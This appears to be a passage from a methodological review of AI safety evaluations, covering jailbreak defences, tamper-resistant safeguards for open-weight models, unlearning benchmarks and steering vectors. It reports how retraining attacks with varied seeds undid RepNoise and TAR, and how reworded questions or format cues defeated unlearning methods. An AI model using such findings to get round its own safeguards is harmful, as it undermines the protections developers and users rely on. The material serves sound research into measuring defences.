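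### The four items in three papers

The table below applies the four-item check to the main effect claims from the three mitigation papers from 2025 and 2026 whose results appear above: Sharma et al., Cunningham et al., and Luo, Han et al. Only one of the claims is about refusal training. The sampling column gives the number of tries, which usually affects a success rate more than temperature does.

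| Claim | Baseline | Model | Tries | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training lowers success from 16% to 14% | Helpful-only model, same prompts | Claude | A tenth of the prompts from human attackers | Rates are approximate |
| Classifiers lower success from 86% to under 5% | Same model without classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 5,681 attacks on ten questions | 95% intervals |
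| New classifiers have fewer vulnerabilities than old ones | Old classifiers on another model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 3.7 | 198,000 and 695,000 attempts | Counts that allow readers to calculate intervals |
| Combined defences lower success by up to 97.4% | Same models without defences | Vicuna 7B v1.5 and a dated GPT-3.5 snapshot | 5 to 80 per goal | No intervals in the results tables |

These three papers serve only as an illustration. They are too few to estimate how common omissions are, they are not a random sample, and their comparisons are unusually full.

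Luo and Han give the most detail about sampling. They tested at a temperature of 1 with a seed of 42 and limited most responses to 2,048 tokens. They list dated IDs for the OpenAI and Anthropic models but only general names for the two Gemini models.

### Safeguards that failed when others repeated the test

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that last even if someone downloads a model and retrains it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two of them, RepNoise and TAR, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Rosati and colleagues had reported that a model with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR was meant to keep a model from regaining knowledge about weapons. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents TAR as the first method to withstand the attacks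 in its tests.

Qi and colleagues downloaded the published models and ran the original code. The original test of RepNoise had no randomness and used one particular order of the training examples. Under those conditions, they reproduced the published result. They then repeated the attack with five random seeds, and the result changed with the order of the examples. The published result was within the range of the five runs, but in two of the settings, the worst run left the model about as harmful as the same model without RepNoise.

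TAR's results varied in the same way. In the published test, the model answered between about 25% and 45% of questions on biological weapons correctly after each of three such attacks. Guessing would give 25%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest score for every attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

An average over seeds would understate this problem. Attackers can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a claim that a safeguard withstands attack is about the worst case. As with repeated responses, more tries raise the chance of success. If each run has a 30% chance of breaking a safeguard, five runs have about an 83% chance of breaking it at least once.

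Results also depended on other details of the test. When Qi and colleagues replaced the original training software with a widely used alternative, the attacks became more reliable. For the first version of TAR, changing the question format changed the score even without any retraining. The model scored about 25% when the test presented the questions as plain text and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. It scored above 45% when the test presented the same questions in the model's usual chat format and people or GPT-4o read its full answers, so much of the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove was still there.

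TAR's developers then released a second version, after finding biology texts in data that was supposed to be free of them. This version did not have the same weakness to the chat format. Readers therefore need to know which versions of the safeguard and the model a result comes from.

Qi and colleagues also compared both versions with the undefended model on a wider range of tests than the original work had used. These are some of the results:

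| Test | No safeguard | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions correct | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems correct | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The safeguard almost destroyed the model's ability to do school mathematics and often made its answers nonsensical. It also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests outside the safeguard's target area.

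Despite these results, such safeguards may still make some attacks harder, and Qi and colleagues say that better versions could do more. The researchers recommend narrower claims, modelled on burglary ratings for safes. One such rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Another team can test a claim like this because it is limited to specified attacks.

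Stronger tests have since overturned other published defence results. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, for example, some attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 97%.

### Can shared benchmarks supply the baseline?

Authors have a reasonable argument for leaving out a baseline. Many use public sets of prompts, standard judges and well-known models, for which other papers have already published the undefended rates. Rerunning the tests costs money and may seem pointless. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one common attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt.

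This argument works only if the published rate is what the authors would have measured themselves. Beyer and colleagues tested that attack on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with small differences in the set-up that a careful researcher might choose:

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Meta's chat template | 77% |
| Meta's chat template, weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
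| No system prompt | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed text that separates the user's message from the model's reply. An author who copied the 85% as a baseline and then tested a useless filter on the 8-bit model would report a false reduction of 14 points. Testing without a system prompt would produce a false reduction of 38 points. The model and attack names are the same in every row.

Shared toolkits could prevent such mismatches by standardising these details, but Beyer and colleagues say many researchers still write their own code because they find the toolkits inflexible, unreliable or hard to learn. Researchers also choose different subsets of the same benchmark, some with as few as 40 prompts, and often don't explain how they chose them. A defence can also change how often a judge is wrong. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding that one judge gave more false positives on models with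 the circuit breakers defence than on the models without it.

Gautam and colleagues are stricter about their own tool. They say that scores are not directly comparable if any of the scenarios, scoring rules, judge, simulated user or sampling settings change. Even with all of these fixed, a safety-trained model's score on a single run typically differed from its ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale.

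There are two better objections to insisting on a new baseline. One is that a large effect will show despite a mismatch in set-up. Beyer and colleagues accept that even small tests can show a method is useful if its effect is large enough. A fall from a copied baseline of 85% to 2% would be convincing under any of the set-ups in the table, provided that the number of tries and the judge were the same. The other objection, which they also discuss, is that machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved quickly although researchers criticised the standard measures of image quality. But anyone can see whether a picture has improved, whereas a useless jailbreak defence may look fine until someone attacks it.

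The work needed to add a baseline also depends on the mitigation. For a filter tested with a fixed list of attack prompts, authors only need to send the list to the model once more without the filter. If the attack adapts to each system, they have to run it twice, which roughly doubles the work. Refusal training takes the most work, because the baseline may require a second training run. A developer that already has a helpful-only model can test it on the same prompts instead.

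## Unlearning results and the models they should be compared with

The ideal attack success rate for a refusal-trained model is zero, but the target score for an unlearned model is above zero, because a model that never saw the forgotten data would still get some questions right by guessing or by reasoning from other knowledge. Researchers therefore need to compare the unlearned model with both the original model, which shows how much the score changed, and a model retrained without the data to be forgotten, which shows what the score should be.

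### Why the lowest score is not the best

Suppose a test has 100 questions on the forgotten topic, each with four possible answers. The original model gets 70% right. The retrained reference gets 25%, as it would by guessing. One unlearning method lowers the score to 2%, and another lowers it to 27%:

| Model | Correct | Change from original | Distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | – | 45 points above |
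| Retrained reference | 25% | −45 points | – |
| Method A | 2% | −68 points | 23 points below |
| Method B | 27% | −43 points | 2 points above |

A model without the knowledge would guess, and the chance of guessing two or fewer answers correctly is less than one in a billion. Method A's model probably refuses every question on the topic or writes nonsense. It might also recognise the right answers and avoid them, in which case it still has the knowledge. A reader who saw only the original model's score for comparison would still prefer method A.

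Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, combine both comparisons in one number:

shift = (unlearned − original) / (retrained − original)

A shift of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the method moved the model as far as retraining would. Gulati and Wunder calculate the shift from loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, but the formula also works with percentages. Method A's shift is 68/45, or 1.51, and method B's is 43/45, or 0.96.

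Method B's score doesn't prove that it removed the knowledge and nothing else, because a badly damaged model would also guess. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) reports that gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the text it is meant to forget less likely, lowered one model's score on hazardous biology questions from 64.7% to 26.8%. The model's general knowledge score also fell, from 58.5% to 40.8%.

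Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, report both reference points for their own method and several older ones. These are some of their results for a model that had memorised a set of books:

| Model | Knowledge to forget | Knowledge to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 0.669 |
| Retrained reference | 0.289 | 0.745 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.030 | 0.196 |
| RMU | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| SimNPO | 0.298 | 0.512 |
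| SHRED | 0.237 | 0.519 |

RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the forgotten topic, has nearly the lowest forgetting score but is useless. Hu and colleagues mark scores far below the reference as over-forgetting. On this test, the older SimNPO comes closer than SHRED to the retrained model's forgetting score and retains almost the same amount of knowledge. SHRED has the advantage of not needing examples of what to keep.

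A general knowledge test can miss the damage unlearning does to related knowledge. In *Learning What to Forget* (2026), one method removed all measured knowledge of the target material, but it also cut the model's score by 97.3% on related material that the model should have kept. The model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, was 45.1% before unlearning and 45.4% after.

### Unlearning as matching a retrained model

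Yoon and colleagues, who would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a retrained model, define it as follows. A developer trains a model on a dataset D and must later remove a precisely specified part of it, the forget set F. The reference is a model trained on everything in D except F. Because training involves chance, repeated retraining would give slightly different models, so the definition compares probability distributions:

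Dist(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ

Dist is a chosen measure of the distance between the two distributions, and τ is the largest distance allowed. Exact unlearning requires the distributions to be identical, while approximate unlearning allows a small difference in either the weights or the behaviour.

Developers may not like some consequences of this definition. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then had to make the model unlearn it. The model could refuse to repeat the original solutions but still solve new problems with the skills it had gained. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, the model would have to lose whatever skill a retrained model would lack.

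Yoon and colleagues would use terms such as "suppression", "editing" or "refusal" for methods with other aims. One example is work based on WMDP, a widely used test with multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers. No defined part of the training data corresponds to the ability WMDP measures. Even where a retrained reference exists, researchers don't always use it. The paper that introduced TOFU, a test with questions about invented authors, compares unlearned models with a retrained one, but Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that used TOFU without that comparison.

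### The case for suppression

The practical objection is that retraining takes too much computation. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls it infeasible for modern language models. A company that wants its chatbot to stop explaining how to enhance a virus can't spend months training a new one for each removal request. The company may also not care how the model would have behaved if it hadn't been trained on certain documents, as long as users can't get the information.

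Matching a retrained model could even be the wrong goal for safety. If the same facts appear in documents outside the forget set, the retrained model will still contain them, and so will a perfectly unlearned one. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and agree that suppression is valuable and often sufficient when the aim is only to control a model's output. They object to calling it unlearning, because readers may then believe that the training data no longer influences the model. This seems right. The disagreement is mostly about which claim a result supports, and a suppression result can be important without being evidence of deletion.

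A paper on suppression still needs a baseline, which is the original model's score on the same questions, and a justified target score. Papers that use WMDP differ on the target. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting, while *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gives the ideal as about 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) estimates the target from the questions themselves. People checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged that 20 tested harmless knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. The original model answered 58% of the test correctly. If unlearning left it guessing on the 108 hazardous questions and performing as before on the other 20, its score would be:

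(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

If the original model knew the answers to all 20 harmless questions, the same calculation would give 37%. A score of 25% on this test may therefore mean that the model has also lost harmless knowledge. The calculation is easy for any author to do, but it assumes that a model without hazardous knowledge can only guess. A good biology student could rule out some wrong answers on a weapons question without having studied weapons.

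When researchers claim to have deleted data from a model but can't retrain the full model, Yoon and colleagues ask them to name the best available substitute and say what it approximates. They suggest retraining only the stage in which the model learned the data, retraining a smaller model, or using a checkpoint from before the data was introduced.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They released the models, so others can unlearn the topic from an unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one. The comparison would be imperfect because the stronger filter removed every document with at least two listed keywords, about 8% of the main training documents, including a lot of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues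 also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool, so even a model that never learned a topic may need other safeguards.

### Testing the test on a retrained model

Retraining takes much less compute when the data to be forgotten was introduced in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 documents, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 200 they wanted to delete. They used the retrained models to check a common test of forgetting before applying it to any unlearning method.

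That test, called membership inference, is meant to distinguish documents the model was trained on from documents it wasn't. Its score, the AUC, is 0.5 when the test can't separate the two groups and close to 0 or 1 when it separates them well. Researchers often take an AUC near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting. Since the retrained models were never fine-tuned on the 200 documents, they should have scored about 0.5.

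Both retrained models scored about 0.47 with scientific abstracts. With books, they scored 0.12 and 0.26, which would normally suggest that deletion had failed. But the comparison books came from a different collection than the deleted ones, so the test partly detected differences between the collections. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison books with unused books from the same collection as the deleted ones, one model's score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They didn't repeat this with the other model.

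They then tested three approximate methods on the abstracts with Llama 3.2 1B. To pass, a model had to have an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, a shift of at least 0.5 on the deleted documents with little change on the others, and almost unchanged prediction of other text. The retrained model passed with all three random seeds, but no setting of any approximate method passed. Four of the seven strengths tried for one method gave an average AUC within the accepted range, but they raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on the documents to be kept to at least 12 times its previous level. A paper reporting only the AUC would have presented these broken models as successes.

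Gulati and Wunder also measured how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original fine-tuning with a new seed produced almost no shift, but a routine update on 200 new documents produced a shift of 0.13 with the abstracts and 0.06 with the books. A small shift is therefore weak evidence of deletion. These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers chose the pass marks themselves.

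A retrained reference model is more useful to the people running the experiment than to outsiders. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch can't demonstrate deletion to an outsider, who has to trust the developer's account of the training data.

### Harmless changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, examined the tests that most unlearning papers used at the time. Of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list, 82% used separate sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should retain. Thaker, Hu and colleagues made small changes to such questions. A normal user could have asked the new questions, which contained no jailbreaks.

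For TOFU, they asked about two authors in one prompt, one whom the model should have forgotten and one whom it should remember. A retrained model invented an answer about the first author and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to prefer refusals declined to answer either question. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to recognise questions about forgotten topics, but it let the model answer both questions correctly. Both methods had seemed to work well when the questions were asked separately.

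For WMDP, they changed the general knowledge questions that a model should still be able to answer. In each one, they replaced a random wrong answer with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the texts used for unlearning. A model unlearned with RMU lost about 28 points of accuracy overall and nearly 30 on college biology, which left it close to guessing. The baseline, the original model, generally did slightly better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones, so the drop can be attributed to RMU rather than to harder questions.

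They also showed how easily a method can exploit the format of a test. The standard software puts a sentence naming the subject before each question. The subject names often included the word "college" for questions the model should still be able to answer, but not for hazardous ones. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on this difference. Without the added sentence, it was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance.

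### Nine methods retested on pictures

A model trained to forget five photographs of Tokyo Tower might still recognise a sixth, so a test on the training examples can exaggerate forgetting. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested nine unlearning methods on two models that accept both images and text. The test covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. For each one, they applied each method to five examples and tested the resulting model on ten others.

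Chew and colleagues also tuned each method separately, because a shared setting can decide which method wins. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two models, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. They chose the settings using only the training examples, so the test questions didn't influence the choice.

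The new rankings differed from published ones. On an earlier test, a recent method called MANU outperformed GADiff, which combines gradient ascent on the material to be forgotten with ordinary training on the rest. On the new test, GADiff ranked first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL-8B, while MANU ranked sixth and fifth. Rankings also varied between the two models, with KL Min third on LLaVA and seventh on Qwen. The two tests used different data, held-out examples and tuning, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

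Chew and colleagues asked about each subject both with a picture and by name. These are the scores on multiple-choice questions for Qwen:

| Model | Forgotten, picture | Forgotten, name | Kept, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| GADiff | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

After unlearning with RMU, the model no longer answers questions about a landmark shown in a photograph, but it can still answer nearly all questions that give the landmark's name. Someone who tested it only with pictures would wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been removed.

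The picture scores for SCRUB and RMU are real examples of scores like the 2% in the worked example. The sample questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. Chew and colleagues rank methods by the average score on retained subjects minus the average score on forgotten ones, so a method gets extra credit for scoring below chance. They have no retrained reference to show how low the score on forgotten subjects should go, because the models learned these subjects in their main training, and removing that knowledge would mean retraining the models from scratch.

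Unlearning results that use a retrained reference model may be too optimistic. Most of them test the removal of facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, the setting in which retraining a reference takes the least compute. These facts are also easier to unlearn. When Chew and colleagues compared them with knowledge from the main training, using the same method and settings, the added facts disappeared mostly in the first pass through the training data, while knowledge from the main training faded much more slowly.

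### Prompts and filters as comparators

A developer can also hide knowledge without changing the model's weights, by telling the model not to use it or by adding a filter that blocks questions about it. If such a simple measure scores as well as an unlearning method, the test doesn't distinguish hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared a simple prompt and a simple filter with published methods on WMDP. The prompt told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could be used to create a weapon. The filter was a second language model that checked whether each question would suit a general college exam. If the question would not, the filter told the main model to give a random wrong answer.

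| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |

RMU beat both simple measures on biology and cybersecurity, so they can't explain all of its effect there. It had no effect on chemistry, where the filter lowered the score by 10 points. Thaker, Hu and colleagues also built a stronger filter by training a classifier on half of the test questions. On the other half, it lowered the biology score to 31.7%, almost the same as RMU. But the classifier needed examples of the test questions, and a developer wouldn't have such examples for real users' questions.

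A simple filter tested on TOFU searched each question and answer for the name of an author to be forgotten, and replaced the answer with a refusal if it found one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others. Such a filter is not unlearning, and a misspelt name would probably defeat it, so a high score on that measure is not evidence that a method has removed anything from the model.

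An unlearning method that only matches a filter on ordinary questions could still be much better for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the filter out. Showing this requires a test that a filter would fail, such as retraining the model on related text and checking whether the knowledge returns. For a hosted chatbot, where users see only the answers, a match is a good reason to choose the filter, which costs less.

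Some newer papers include such baselines. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares its method with two kinds of prompting and a guardrail, among others. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), an intervention that doesn't change the weights lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5% and the general knowledge score by less than a point. A method that changes the weights has to beat that result, or hold up longer under attack, to be worth using.

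### The four items and the reference in five papers

The table below lists one paper from 2025 or 2026 for each of five ways to choose a reference: retraining the fine-tuning stage, using retrained models supplied with a benchmark, training from scratch on filtered data, estimating a target score, and using only the original model. It shows the range of practice but not how common each choice is. The fourth column gives the kind of output that each test scores, because sampling settings matter only when a model generates text.

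| Paper | Baseline | Model | Output scored | Uncertainty | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder | Model before deletion | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Probabilities, no sampling | Three seeds with standard deviations | Yes, for each model and dataset |
| Hu and colleagues | Model before unlearning | Named models with 1 to 8 billion parameters | Probabilities and generated text | Single figures in the main results | Yes, on three of four benchmarks |
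| O'Brien and colleagues | Same design, unfiltered data | Released 6.9-billion-parameter models | Multiple-choice answers | Two strengths of filter | The filtered models |
| *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* | Original score of 58% | Gemma 2 9B | Multiple-choice answers | A range for the ideal score | Estimated score of about 30% |
| Chew and colleagues | Original model | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | Multiple-choice and written answers, no decoding settings given | One training seed | None |

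All five results have a baseline. They differ most in what that baseline is, and so in the claims they can support. Gulati and Wunder can say whether a method deleted particular documents from a small model, while Chew and colleagues can say only that a model answers fewer questions than before.

Baselines for multiple-choice tests also seem easier to reproduce than attack success rates, which can change by tens of points depending on the judge or the number of tries. Three of the papers above report starting scores of 44.0%, 44.5% and 43.1% for Zephyr-7B, an open model, on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. An author who borrowed any of these scores would be off by less than two points, provided the question format stayed the same.

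## Steering results and the controls they need

To get a pre-mitigation baseline for steering, researchers only need to rerun the same model with the steering vector's strength set to zero. This baseline shows how much steering changed the model's behaviour, but not whether a one-sentence instruction would have worked as well, or whether almost any vector of the same size would have had a similar effect.

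### From contrasting examples to a vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates the activations for every token. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 at layer 13. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Every question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. Their procedure is typical:

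1. Run the model on 250 questions with the matching answer attached, and record the activations at the answer.
2. Repeat this with the other answer, and take the difference between the two recordings for each question.
3. Average the 250 differences. The result is the steering vector, s.
4. While the model processes new questions, add a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer:

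steered activation = activation + λ × s

The multiplier λ is the strength. A negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

To repeat a steering result, another team needs to know the layer, the strength, the token positions and the examples that produced the vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) took its best refusal vectors from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B, each at a different token position. The wording of the examples matters too. When Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions in different prompt formats, the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 0 means two vectors are at right angles and 1 means they point the same way.

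A steering strength is also hard to interpret without the method's details. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* ran most of its vector methods at strengths from 0.2 to 5, but ran one at strengths from 5 to 500.

Readers also need to know how researchers chose the steering strength. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how well a vector works and the gap between its positive and negative examples. Researchers therefore usually have to try several strengths, and the best one may look good by chance. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time and a vector has no effect. If researchers test it at 14 strengths, with 100 requests at each and all results independent, the lowest of the 14 success rates will be about 13% on average.

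*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by choosing the best of 14 steering strengths on half of its test instructions and scoring it on the other half. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* chose strengths on the full English test set for some of its comparisons, and acknowledges that this may make those results look somewhat too good.

### When the average hides reversals

Braun and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the matching answer, with and without steering, on 500 test questions per behaviour. They built the vectors with seven prompt formats. With every format, the average preference across the 36 behaviours moved in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of the individual results, depending on the format, moved the other way. That share varied even more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%.

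If a paper reports only the average change in score, readers can't tell whether steering lowered the score on some prompts. If steering raises the score by 3 points on 60 prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other 40, the average rises by 1 point, the same as if the score had risen by 1 point on every prompt.

These reversals don't come from random sampling, because Braun and colleagues compared the model's internal scores for the two answers and generated no text. A lower score doesn't always change the answer the model would choose, so the share of answers that got worse may be smaller than 29%. The results also cover only one model, from 2023, and only multiple-choice questions.

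A steering vector could lower the overall attack success rate and still make some harmful requests more likely to succeed. These reversals matter in a safety test because attackers look for whatever still works. Authors can reveal them by reporting how many requests changed in each direction with steering, alongside the same counts for changes between two unsteered runs.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better, with fewer reversals, when the differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. Researchers can calculate this similarity before they test the vector, so it gives them a partial warning of weak or reversed steering.

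### What each comparator rules out

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 requests, and steering with a refusal vector lowers this to 10. If an instruction to refuse harmful requests also lowers it to 10, the vector works but is no better than the instruction on this test. If a random vector of the same size lowers it to 12, most of the fall probably comes from disturbing the model. The steered model might be writing nonsense, which a judge would correctly mark as harmless. A comparison with only the unsteered model can't distinguish these cases, because it shows a fall from 40 to 10 in both.

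Steering vectors for traits other than refusal can also affect safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as openness and a tendency to hallucinate, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and reports changes in attack success relative to the unsteered model. A vector that changes attack success therefore isn't necessarily a refusal vector.

### Instructions as a comparator

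Wu and colleagues compared steering with instructions on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, that the model had to work into its answers. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that fails completely on one gets zero. These are averages over two Gemma 2 models and two layers of each:

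| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Instruction | 0.894 |
| Best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| Best steering method, a trained vector | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, some of which seem to correspond to concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled these features more carefully and chose a strength for each one. With these changes, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a fine-tuning method, but still worse than instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison with instructions can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow them, but accept that it matters for most practical uses. Instructions take the least effort to use, and someone choosing a safeguard has no reason to discount their results because of this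 training.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, closed the gap between steering and instructions by studying what an instruction does inside the model. An instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the instruction's effect in every layer, with a strength that varies by token. On the AxBench test at layer 20, the method scored 0.871 against 0.731 for an instruction on Gemma 2 2B, and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model.

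In a test of formatting rules, the same version did worse than an instruction on all four models. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined it with the instruction, accuracy was 6.7 to 14.5 points higher than with the instruction alone, though the answers were slightly less coherent. Safety papers could include this comparison too, because most developers already have a system prompt and want to know what steering would add to it.

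None of these tests involved an attacker. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that hidden instructions in a prompt can override the developer's, so steering might resist attacks better even if it scores lower on ordinary requests. To support that claim, researchers would have to run the same attacks on a steered model and on a model given a safety instruction.

### Side effects at the same time

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests 23 methods, including instructions and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models. It measures eleven side effects, such as changes in knowledge, mathematics, bias, jailbreak success and refusals of harmless requests. If a steering method made a model express the concept more strongly than an instruction did, it also caused more side effects on average.

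The paper's results for English prompts on the 9B model show the trade-off. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Steering that imitates an instruction | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Control vector | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

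Heyman and Vandeputte's method has the largest effect here, but it reduces relevance five times as much as the instruction does. At the chosen strength, it worsened the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 12% of each measure's range.

An average of eleven measures depends on how each is weighted, so the researchers recalculated it with a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of cases with weights drawn evenly from all the possibilities, no method beat the instruction on both effect and side effects. When a few measures got most of the weight, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. A developer who cares mostly about one side effect might therefore reach a different conclusion. The ranking of methods by refusals of harmless requests also had little in common with most of the other rankings.

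Side effects can also be larger outside the test conditions. On the 2B model, 11 of 13 methods reduced relevance more in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English, although the concept usually appeared about as strongly.

### How much a meaningless push can do

The control vector in the table came from randomly divided examples, and it barely changed anything. But each method ran at the strength that gave it the best overall score, and for a meaningless vector that strength is likely to have little effect. The result therefore doesn't show what the control vector would do if applied as strongly as the other methods.

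In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B with a vector meant to stop it from agreeing with users' mistakes. Vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so they adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. They measured this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

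The real vector raised the model's preference for the right answer by 4.23 on the study's scale. On average, 320 random directions raised it by 1.12, 26.5% as much. None matched the real vector, so its direction clearly mattered. But a paper that compared it only with the unsteered model would have attributed the whole increase to the vector's meaning, even though random directions could produce part of it.

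Luo and colleagues also tested 640 directions that resembled the real vector to varying degrees. Combined with the random ones, they show how the effect depends on cosine similarity to the real vector:

| Average cosine similarity | Share of the real vector's effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 1.00 | 100% |

A direction with a similarity of 0.30 to the vector had almost three-quarters of its effect. A comparison with random directions can therefore show that a vector works better than an arbitrary one, but not that it is the model's only direction for honesty or refusal. This table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model, and for other vectors the effect may fall faster or more slowly as similarity decreases.

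Half of the 640 came from a control that looks stricter. Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative example in some pairs, which should remove its meaning while keeping everything else. Often it didn't. If every pair's difference pointed in exactly the same direction, random swaps would only make the total shorter or reverse it, and rescaling would restore either the original vector or its opposite. Real differences agree only partly, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree. Luo and colleagues estimate how widely the controls' similarity to the real vector will vary from two root-mean-square (RMS) averages over the pairs:

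spread of similarity ≈ RMS of each difference's component along the average direction / RMS of each difference's length

The formula predicted a spread of 0.61 in this experiment, and the measured value was 0.58. Using more pairs doesn't reduce the spread. A quarter of the swapped controls had a similarity to the real vector above 0.5. Four of the 320 controls beat the real vector, so it failed the strict statistical test that Luo and colleagues had chosen in advance. But all four had similarities above 0.8, so they were close to copies of the real vector. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the similarities of such controls along with the test result.

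Other papers use simpler controls. In a single run, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear change with random directions. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, replaced one of the plane's two directions with a random one. Most models became harder to steer. Qwen2.5-7B did not, but the plane still contained one meaningful direction, so this exception doesn't show that any direction would work.

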